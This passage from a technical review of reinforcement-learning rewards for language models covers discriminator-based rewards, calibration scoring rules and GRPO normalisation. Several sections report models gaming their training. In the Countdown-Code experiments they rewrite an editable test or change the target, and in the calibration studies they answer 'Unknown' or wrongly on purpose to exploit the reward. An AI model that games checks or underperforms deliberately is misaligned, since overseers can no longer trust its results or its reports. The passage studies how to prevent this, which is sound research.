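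The second reward can be negative, so a correct output that looks machine-made would earn less than a wrong one. The last two are never negative but have no upper limit, so one extreme score can dominate an update. Using *D* itself avoids both problems.

Adversarial training is often unstable, so VARL includes several safeguards. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy's starting model with a classification layer, and trains alone for 20 steps. It is trained only on policy outputs that pass the checker, alongside the demonstrations, so it learns how correct outputs differ from demonstrations without having to recognise errors. The discriminator's updates pause whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80%, because if it became too accurate, nearly every policy output would score close to 0 and the policy would have little to learn from. Half of its policy examples are recent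 and half are sampled randomly from the whole run, which helps it keep detecting patterns that the policy stopped producing earlier.

### Bug fixes and stories

Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on faulty Python programs from programming contests, with 22,000 for training and 500 for testing. Each program came with unit tests and a human-written fix. The discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix, but not the policy's reasoning.

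VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone raised accuracy about as much, but it led to the wholesale rewriting described earlier. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones, although its reward did not measure edit size. Supervised training on the human fixes also produced small edits, but did little to improve accuracy.

One faulty program used the wrong operator for powers and stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing. The supervised model corrected the operator but not the sorting error. The model trained on tests alone replaced the program with a new algorithm, which was also wrong. The VARL model corrected both errors and left the rest almost unchanged.

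The second experiment used 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a popular human story. Stories have no reference answer, so a language model acted as the checker by picking the better of the generated story and the human one. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, made the final comparisons. VARL raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against human stories from 2% to 22%.

Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but a much narrower range of stories. More than half were ominous, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with any other method. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mixture across 15 features, such as genre, pacing and tone.

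The feature comparison favours VARL somewhat, because its discriminator trained on short descriptions of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, which cover much of what the 15 features measure. Language models also did all the judging. Even at 22%, GPT-5.5 usually chose the human story.

### A test that the model can edit

The third experiment used an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), designed to measure specification gaming exactly. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with 54/2 + 29. The model writes its answer in one file and returns it with a second file that contains the test. The reward program runs the returned test, so the model can pass by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number that is easier to reach. Researchers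 can still calculate the true accuracy by checking the arithmetic against the original problem.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to cheat on their own. They then gave the others supervised training on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but this filter cannot remove cheating solutions, which also pass. After further reinforcement learning, the two worst-affected models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated more than 96% of the time, while a Llama model of similar size still almost never did.

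In supervised datasets of 2,000 solutions, raising the proportion of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made three smaller models start cheating earlier. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, eventually cheated about 19% of the time with 5% cheating examples and about half the time with 10% or 20%.

Damani and colleagues tested VARL in a harder setting, where 10% of the demonstrations, generated by o4-mini, cheated. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these demonstrations with supervised learning, then compared ways of training it further. When trained on the editable test alone, the model stopped doing the arithmetic. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training on the true reward did, and ended with a cheating rate of 1%. Cheating rose around step 30 but soon fell again. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the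 discriminator learned to classify it as the policy's output.

### Why the KL penalty failed

A simpler way to keep a policy close to its demonstrations is to train the policy on them first, then add a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 in Countdown-Code, and the cheating rate stayed above 96% with all three.

They attribute this to the penalty's focus on individual tokens. A cheating answer repeats much of the code in an honest one, so most of its tokens remain likely under the reference model even though the whole answer is plainly different. This explanation is incomplete because the expected token penalties add up to the KL divergence between whole outputs. A more basic problem is that KL divergence depends on how rare an output is under the reference model, regardless of why it is rare.

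Suppose the reference model cheats in 1 in 100 outputs. A policy that always cheats, in the same ways, has a KL divergence from it of log 100, or 4.6. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046, while cheating every time raises the pass rate from about 20% to 100%. Even if the reference model cheated in one in a million outputs, the penalty would be 0.14.

In the one-in-100 case, a KL penalty would need a coefficient of about 0.17 to cancel the gain. Damani and colleagues did not test a coefficient that large, so their results do not show that every KL penalty fails. But a strong penalty also discourages real improvement. In the story experiment, a coefficient of 0.01 already limited the gain in win rate, and the stories were still less human-like than VARL's.

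The discriminator's score for a cheating output, by contrast, falls as cheating spreads. If 96% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, compared with 10% of demonstrations, the best discriminator scores a cheating output 0.1/1.06, or about 0.09, and an honest solution 0.9/0.94, or about 0.96, which is roughly ten times as high.

Cheating still earns more than an honest failure, which gets 0. In a group with seven failures and one cheating output with a reward of 0.09, GRPO's usual normalisation would give the cheating output an advantage of +2.65, the same as an honest success would get in its place. VARL's version of GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is 0.08, compared with 0.84 for an honest success with a reward of 0.96. This change may have contributed to the low cheating rate, although the researchers did not test it separately.

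### When the demonstrations cheat

In theory, the discriminator should not have pushed cheating as low as 1%. Its reward is neutral when cheating is as common among the policy's passing outputs as among the demonstrations, which here means 10%. At 1%, an optimal discriminator would give cheating a reward of 0.91 and honest solutions 0.48, which would encourage more cheating. Perhaps this didn't happen because rare behaviour appears in few groups, so even a high reward for it seldom affects an update. The real discriminator may also have failed to detect such a small difference.

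If most demonstrations cheated, the same reward would train the policy to cheat. For example, if 80% of demonstrations and half of the policy's passing outputs cheated, cheating solutions would score 0.62 and honest ones 0.29. The checker would not help, because it accepts both. Damani and colleagues therefore limit their claim to demonstrations that contain desirable behaviour.

### Training without a checker

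Rewarding the policy for matching the demonstrations did little to improve correctness in these experiments. When Damani and colleagues removed the checker and used only the discriminator's score as the reward, the policy made small, human-like edits but fixed no more bugs than before. In Countdown-Code, the policy seldom cheated, but its accuracy barely improved. The size of an edit is visible in the text, but judging whether it works requires understanding the program.

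A discriminator that reasons about the answers can do better. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, which trains one language model to act as both policy and critic. The critic receives an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. In mathematics, the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic gets 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward whenever the critic's confidence is below 55%.

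The table compares RARO with supervised training on the same expert answers and with reinforcement learning that uses a checker. Countdown here is a puzzle with no editable test, and DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems. The poetry column shows how often GPT-5 chose the policy's poem over a published poem by a human.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
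|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| With a checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | Not possible |

RARO performed nearly as well as training with the checker on Countdown, where verifying a solution takes only simple arithmetic. On DeepMath, where verification can be as hard as solving the problem, it achieved about 60% of the gain from training with the checker for the 7-billion-parameter model. It also needed more training steps.

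The expert answers in DeepMath are the reference answers, without reasoning, so the critic can do much of its job by checking whether the two answers in a pair agree. The results therefore don't show that a model can learn mathematics from resemblance alone. When the critic had to classify single answers without the expert's for comparison, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. Removing the critic's reasoning was worse still, because the critic then labeled every pair a tie.

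*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a discriminator simple enough for a person to inspect. The method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products gives the discriminator's output, *D*, and the policy's reward is log *D*. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and a DeepSeek model, not from humans as the title suggests.

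Supervised training on 4,000 demonstrations gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a win rate of 79.0% against its original version, as judged by a language model. Adding PARED raised this to 85.8%, while directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%. For a Gemma model, direct maximisation did better, with a win rate of 75.9% compared with 61.8% for PARED.

It is also unclear whether closer imitation caused the gains. In the runs that began with supervised training, the policy's features moved further from those of the demonstrations during PARED training.

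### Length as a shortcut

A discriminator can easily detect length, and a policy can easily change it. When Damani and colleagues gave VARL's discriminator whole stories instead of short descriptions, it relied heavily on length. If the policy's stories are longer than the human ones, the discriminator favours short stories, and the policy shortens its own. If the policy overshoots, the discriminator favours long stories. Response length swung widely during training, and the judge scored the policy's stories lower. The descriptions hid length and let the discriminator focus on plot and style.

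When the discriminator is fixed, response length can drift in one direction without correction. Wiliński and colleagues fitted PARED's discriminator once and froze it. It gave positive weights to length, and the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the policy was exploiting the reward, and the discriminator scored its response as more expert than a demonstration in about 92% of pairs.

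Refitting the discriminator on recent responses during training kept the average response length near 648 tokens. The researchers also tried removing length from the features. The table shows win rates for the Qwen model after supervised training.

| Discriminator | Length included | Length excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

Excluding length worked almost as well as refitting. But designers can exclude only the shortcuts they have identified, while refitting can also correct unanticipated ones if they show up in the features.

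The policy can also exploit a critic that is retrained only on recent outputs. Cai and colleagues found that their critic forgot old patterns, and the policy seemed to cycle through a set of answers that temporarily passed as the expert's. After about 300 steps, the critic's rewards swung sharply, and the critic eventually labeled every pair a tie, which left the policy with no training signal. Drawing half of the critic's examples from all past answers prevented this collapse in mathematics. In poetry, the rewards still rose and fell during training, and Cai and colleagues leave open whether this was harmful instability or a sign that several styles of poem were equally good.

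## Rewards for stated probabilities

A language model can also describe a distribution in words by stating how likely its answer is to be right. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Pass/fail training works against calibration because it doesn't penalize a wrong guess, however confident the model was.

### Proper scoring rules

Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule *S*(*q*, *c*) turns the two into a penalty. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

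$$p\,S(q, 1) + (1-p)\,S(q, 0)$$

The rule is proper if no confidence has a lower expected penalty than *q* = *p*. Most work on language models uses one of two proper rules:

$$S_{\text{Brier}} = (q - c)^2, \qquad S_{\log} = -c \ln q - (1-c) \ln(1-q)$$

The Brier score comes from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on weather forecasts. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Under the log score, the expected penalty is 0.61 for stating 70% and infinite for stating 100%, because the answer might be wrong.

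If the penalty is the gap between *q* and *c* without squaring, the scoring rule is not proper. In this example, the expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest 70% but only 0.30 for 100%, so the rule favours the same all-or-nothing behaviour as an exact-match reward.

Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximises its expected reward for a given answer by stating its true confidence, but the rule does not reward right answers more than wrong ones. The expected Brier penalty for an honest confidence *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. If the reward measures only calibration, a model can score perfectly by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of zero.

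### Adding a reward for correctness

The calibration reward that Puri and colleagues extend is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define it as correctness minus the Brier penalty:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

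The expected reward is therefore highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. If the patient has a 60% chance of appendicitis and a 40% chance of a kidney stone, answering "appendicitis" with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. The same answer with 100% confidence earns 0.20, "kidney stone" with 40% confidence earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

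The log score does not have this property. With an honest confidence, correctness minus the log penalty has the expected value

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) = p - H(p)$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence again earns exactly 0, but an honest attempt can now earn less than that.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus log |
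|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Below about 65%, giving up has a higher expected reward than trying. Below 27%, even a small improvement in the answer lowers the expected reward, so training can gradually push a weak policy towards giving up.

Damani and colleagues derive a general condition for avoiding this. If a right answer earns λ before the penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer changes with *p* at the rate

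$$\lambda - \big[S(p, 1) - S(p, 0)\big]$$

The bracket is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong after stating a confidence of *p*. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is just large enough to offset it. For the log score it is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed λ is large enough. With λ = 1 and a stated confidence of 10%, for instance, the reward is −1.30 for a right answer and −0.11 for a wrong one.

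### From the bandit to HotpotQA

The researchers tested this exploit on a five-armed bandit, a device that repeatedly picks one of five numbered arms with fixed but unknown probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model received zero to five past picks and had to predict the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1, which doesn't correspond to any arm, with confidence 0 if it was really unsure.

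After training with the Brier version, the model was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. With the log version, it answered −1 with confidence 0 on nearly every task, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy. This fits the formula, because under the log version, reporting 34% confidence in an answer that has a 34% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30, while answering −1 with confidence 0 earns 0.

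The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table reports accuracy and expected calibration error. To compute this error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, then averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting larger groups more heavily.

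| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier only, starting from the correctness-only model | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
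| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Correctness minus log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. The correctness-only model gave 90% to 100% confidence almost every time, and its average Brier penalty was 0.37. A model with RLCR's accuracy that gave 62% confidence every time would have a penalty of 0.24, and RLCR's actual penalty was 0.21. RLCR's confidence also carried some information about individual answers. When a right answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, the right one had the higher confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the correctness-only model.

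The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on the Brier penalty alone destroyed the model's accuracy, as the theory predicts, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. The researchers prevented this by applying the reward only to the tokens that analyse and state the confidence. Ye and colleagues similarly kept a majority reward from affecting answers. With this change, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

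The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of gaming. It was slightly less accurate than the Brier version. They gave the log penalty its full weight and describe no clipping (limiting how extreme a confidence can be), so the incentive to give up was the same as in the bandit experiment. They suggest that gaming depends on the data and model size. The bandit prompt also described the exploit, whereas the model had to discover it on HotpotQA.

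The test may also have missed some gaming. Its questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, so a model had the least to gain from giving up. A model that had learned to give up only when a paragraph was missing could still have scored well.

### A study of confidence reward hacking

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this selective kind of gaming and calls it confidence reward hacking. The model answers wrongly or abstains on purpose because low confidence in a wrong answer earns more reward than an honest attempt. The paper describes a reward as two functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. A scheme with a proper scoring rule is hackable if a right answer earns less than a wrong one at confidences near zero.

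The table lists the main schemes they tested and when giving up has the highest expected reward.

| Scheme | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Giving up pays best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Log only | ln *q* | ln(1 − *q*) | *p* is below 1 |
| Brier only | −(1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | *p* is below 1 |
| Correctness, full log | 1 + ln *q* | ln(1 − *q*) | *p* is below 0.648 |
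| Correctness, double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² | −2*q*² | *p* is below 0.5 |
| Correctness, small log | 1 + 0.188 ln *q* | 0.188 ln(1 − *q*) | Never, if *q* is clipped |
| Correctness, Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | Never |
| Brier–log hybrid | *q* | *q* + ln(1 − *q*) | Never |

The Brier score is therefore safe only if its weight *k* relative to correctness is small enough. An answer with an honestly stated probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average, which is never negative when *k* is at most 1. With *k* = 2, it is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and one half.

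The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each scheme on two math datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA with and without missing paragraphs. The next table shows accuracy on some of the test sets.

| Scheme | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard | HotpotQA, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
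| Log only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, full log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness, double Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness, small log | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
| Correctness, Brier (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

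Rewarding calibration alone drove accuracy almost to zero everywhere. The two hackable schemes that include correctness did more damage on harder questions. Under double Brier on HotpotQA with gaps, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. The full log score, which has a higher threshold, did more harm at both levels. By the end of training, some hacked models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Neither scheme did much harm on the complete HotpotQA questions, where the model is usually right, so the apparent safety of the log score in the earlier experiment may not extend to harder questions.

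The thresholds do not predict every result. The correctness-only model answered only a third of the hard BigMath problems correctly, yet double Brier hardly reduced accuracy. A model can give up selectively only if it can tell which questions it is likely to fail and happens to try giving up during training. Tan and colleagues leave open when an incentive to give up leads to hacking. They warn that selective hacking is hard to notice because overall accuracy can rise while the model abandons its hardest questions.

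### Clipping and scaling the log score

Clipping prevented hacking only when combined with a smaller weight. In all these experiments, the model stated a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. This capped the log penalty at ln 202, or about 5.3, even in the full log scheme, which models still hacked.

The small log scheme multiplies the penalty by 1/ln 202, or 0.188, so that the largest possible penalty is 1. At the lowest confidence, a right answer then earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one earns −0.0009, so being right is still slightly better. Accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model. Keeping right answers ahead of wrong ones without reducing the weight would require forbidding confidences below about 27%, which would defeat much of the purpose of asking for them.

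### Confidence as a bet at many thresholds

Schemes that never favour giving up have a common structure. Consider a quiz that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Now imagine that the model faces such a quiz at every threshold *t* at once. Stating a confidence of *q* amounts to answering wherever *t* is below *q* and abstaining elsewhere. If the designer gives each threshold a weight *w*(*t*), the total rewards are

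$$\text{right: } \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

A weight of 2(1 − *t*) gives exactly the RLCR reward, and a weight of 1 at every threshold gives the Brier–log hybrid. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme has this form, apart from constants that are at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. Viewing rewards as weights on thresholds also helps explain why half a point for abstaining did little to improve calibration on HotpotQA. That reward tests the model only at a threshold of 50%, so the model never has to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%.

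The weights determine which mistakes are penalized most. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, RLCR deducts 0.04 for stating either 50% or 90%. The hybrid gives more weight to high thresholds, so it deducts 0.05 for stating 50% but 0.13 for stating 90%. Tan and colleagues ordered a series of such rewards from light to heavy penalties for overconfidence. For three models, average confidence relative to accuracy generally fell as the penalties grew. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DeepMath, which often broke the required answer format.

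A non-hackable scheme can still provide a weak incentive to answer well. On the easy DeepMath problems, the hybrid reached 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness only. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the hybrid adds little reward for improving a poor answer. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 30% adds 0.20 to the expected reward under correctness only, 0.08 under RLCR and 0.05 under the hybrid.

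### Stating several answers at once

RLCR pays for one answer, so a model that believes in appendicitis at 60% should never mention the kidney stone. Puri and colleagues train a model to list *K* different answers after a single chain of reasoning, each with its own confidence. For answers *a*₁ to *a*_K, where *c*ᵢ is 1 if *a*ᵢ is right and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

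The first term counts right answers and the second is the average Brier penalty. If the stated confidence in an answer equals its probability *p* of being right, the answer adds *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* to the expected reward. This amount rises with *p*, so the best list contains the *K* answers most likely to be right. The policy can earn the maximum expected reward by writing the same list every time. Each output already contains different answers, so the reward does not need to compare rollouts.

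The reward needs a rule against repeated answers. With *K* = 2, listing appendicitis at 60% and a kidney stone at 40% earns 0.76 on average, but listing appendicitis twice would earn 0.96. Puri and colleagues therefore set the whole reward to zero if any answers are identical. When a question has only one right answer, they also withhold a separate reward for correct formatting if the confidences add up to more than 1.

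The experiments used 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on three tasks with *K* = 3. In DDXPlus, the model gives plausible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, and usually several answers are right. The version of HotpotQA used here leaves out at least one paragraph needed to answer each question. In MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, any program that works is correct. The table compares this method with RLCR models that answered each question three separate times. For DDXPlus and HotpotQA, repeated answers appear to count only once.

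| Task | Method | Right answers per set | Top answer right | Tokens per set | Calibration error of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Single answers | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus | List of three | 0.77 | 43% | 510 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | Single answers | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | List of three | 0.27 | 19% | 622 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | Single answers | 0.89 | 27% | 518 | 0.53 |
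| MBPP | List of three | 1.38 | 48% | 251 | 0.37 |

The lists contained more right answers. They also used less than half as many tokens, because the model did not have to repeat its reasoning. The gain on DDXPlus required training. When the researchers prompted the single-answer model for three diagnoses, it gave an average of only 0.49 right ones. In a version without confidences, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses, compared with four among 30 single answers.

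The top diagnosis, however, was right 12 percentage points less often. The reward ignores the order of the list, so a right answer in third place gets the same reward as one in first. On MBPP the top answer improved greatly over the single-answer model's, but that model was a weak baseline. It was right 27% of the time, compared with 37% for the untrained model when prompted for three programs.

Calibration became worse on HotpotQA. The model tended to state confidences that added up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model already had, which training failed to remove. The reward penalizes this tendency only slightly. If each answer has a 9% chance of being right and the model states 33% for each, the extra penalty is about 0.06 per list, while one more right answer adds almost 1.

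The rule against identical answers does not guarantee substantively different answers either. One MBPP exercise is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. In a sample list of three programs for this exercise, one counts digits by repeated division. The other two convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in whether they store the intermediate results.

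## Combining a distributional reward with correctness

The calibration experiments showed that a second reward can be harmless at one weight and ruinous at another. Category rewards raise the same problem. If a designer wants a fifth of all programs in Go, the category reward alone pays as much for a broken Go program as for a working one. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore combined it with correctness in two ways:

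$$\text{additive: } \alpha c + (1-\alpha) R, \qquad \text{gated: } c\,(1 + \lambda R)$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R* is the category reward. In the additive form, every rollout receives its category reward, and α sets the weight of correctness relative to that reward. In the gated form, wrong answers receive 0 in every category, and λ sets how much the category changes the reward for a right answer.

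Without GRPO's normalisation, training on the additive reward increases α times the accuracy minus (1 − α) times the distance from the target distribution. Wrong answers count towards the category shares, so a policy can reach part of its target share of Go programs with programs that don't work. The gated reward doesn't have an objective this simple, and Kulkarni and colleagues call it a heuristic.

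The gated form is also sensitive to constants added to the category reward. GAPO's reward and the squared L2 reward differ by a constant of 1, which has no effect in the additive form. In the gated form with λ = 2, a right answer receives 1.25 if its category reward is +0.125 and 0.25 if it is −0.375, a ratio of five to one. Adding 1 to both category rewards changes the totals to 3.25 and 2.25, which cuts the ratio to about 1.4 to one and so weakens the relative preference for the rarer category.

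### Break-even weights

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, five are in category A, two in B, one in C and none in D, and the target is a quarter each. Under forward KL, the category reward is −0.60 for A and +1.00 for C. In the additive form, a right answer in A earns α − 0.60(1 − α), while a wrong answer in C earns 1 − α. The wrong answer scores higher when α is below 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. More generally, if the wrong answer's category reward is higher by Δ, the two answers score equally at α = Δ/(1 + Δ).

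In the gated form, a right answer in A earns 1 − 0.60λ under forward KL. This reward is negative when λ exceeds about 1.67, so the right answer then scores worse than any wrong one. For the same reason, Damani and colleagues rejected discriminator rewards that can go negative.

| Distance | Gap between C and A | Wrong C beats right A when α is below | Right A scores below 0 when λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
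| Squared L2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Forward KL | 1.60 | 0.62 | 1.67 |
| Reverse KL | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.09 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.38 | 0.28 | 5.6 |

The gaps can be larger in practice. With Kulkarni and colleagues' peaked target (a third for each of three categories) and groups of 16, forward KL gives a reward of 4.33 to a lone rollout in a wanted category and −1 to any rollout in an excluded one. That gap of 5.33 makes the break-even weight 0.84. Of the four correctness weights they tested (0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55), only 0.90 is high enough to always rank right answers above wrong ones. Under squared L2, the largest possible gap is 1.21 and the break-even weight is 0.547, so all four weights are high enough.

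### GRPO can cancel the weight

Suppose all eight answers are right, so each additive reward is α + (1 − α)*R*. Subtracting the group's mean removes α, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor (1 − α). Under forward KL, the advantages are −0.65 for A, +0.47 for B and +2.33 for C, whether α is 0.55 or 0.99. This ignores the small constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The gated form gives the same advantages for every positive λ.

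If all eight answers are wrong, the gated rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The additive form gives the same advantages as before, so even with 99% of the weight on correctness, an all-wrong group trains the policy on its category mixture at full strength.

The weight matters in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If only the answer in C is wrong, its advantage is −2.63 at α = 0.90 and +0.69 at α = 0.55. At α = 0.55, each right answer in A has an advantage of −0.75.

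Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large a reward is. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation systems, where the reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one list in a group of eight scores a hit, its advantage is +2.65 whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. This was a worst case, and the division still helped a 2-billion-parameter model in the same study.

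Without the division, the weight works as intended. In the group where every answer is right, C's advantage becomes 0.125 at α = 0.90 and 0.56 at α = 0.55. The balance between problems also changes. Bay and Yearick show that, with a correctness reward alone, the update without the division follows raw accuracy and gives no extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

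Experiments have given conflicting results on whether removing the division helps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results with noisy, finely graded rewards but made little difference with pass/fail rewards in mathematics. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With the division, 76.3% of the outputs had the right format, compared with none without it. This may be because the division amplifies differences in format when the rollouts in a group are equally correct, and without it the larger correctness reward dominated.

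GDPO instead normalises each reward separately within the group, then applies the weights and adds the results. In the group of eight right answers, correctness contributes nothing and the category advantages keep their weight. Format compliance in the tool-calling test rose to 80.7%. Separate normalisation still discards the size of the category reward, so a group slightly off target gets as strong a correction as one far off.

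### Subtracting the mean also weakens the distributional reward

When rewards depend on the whole group, even GRPO's baseline affects the weight. A rollout that differs from the others raises their diversity rewards as well as its own. This raises the group's mean, which lowers the rollout's own advantage. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculated the effect for a bonus based on comparisons between pairs of rollouts. In a group of *G*, the average update keeps only this fraction of the weight that the bonus has in the gradient of the group's average reward:

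$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

The fraction of the weight that GRPO keeps is zero for two rollouts, one third for four and three sevenths for eight. How much of this reduction matters depends partly on whether the designer wants to credit a rollout for improving the others' rewards. MaD-RL's derivation treats the category frequencies as fixed, so it is not meant to give that credit. By that standard, GRPO keeps twice as much of the weight, or six sevenths with eight rollouts, but still none with two.

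If a symmetric bonus is simply added to the reward, a designer who wants the full group gradient can compensate by multiplying the bonus by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight. No such correction works for a product such as *q*(1 + λ*D*), where *q* is quality and *D* is the average distance from the other rollouts. With two rollouts, GRPO's advantage for the first is

$$\frac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d)$$

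where *d* is the distance between them. Two different answers of equal quality get zero, as do two copies of one answer. If their quality differs, a larger λ only strengthens the push towards the better one.

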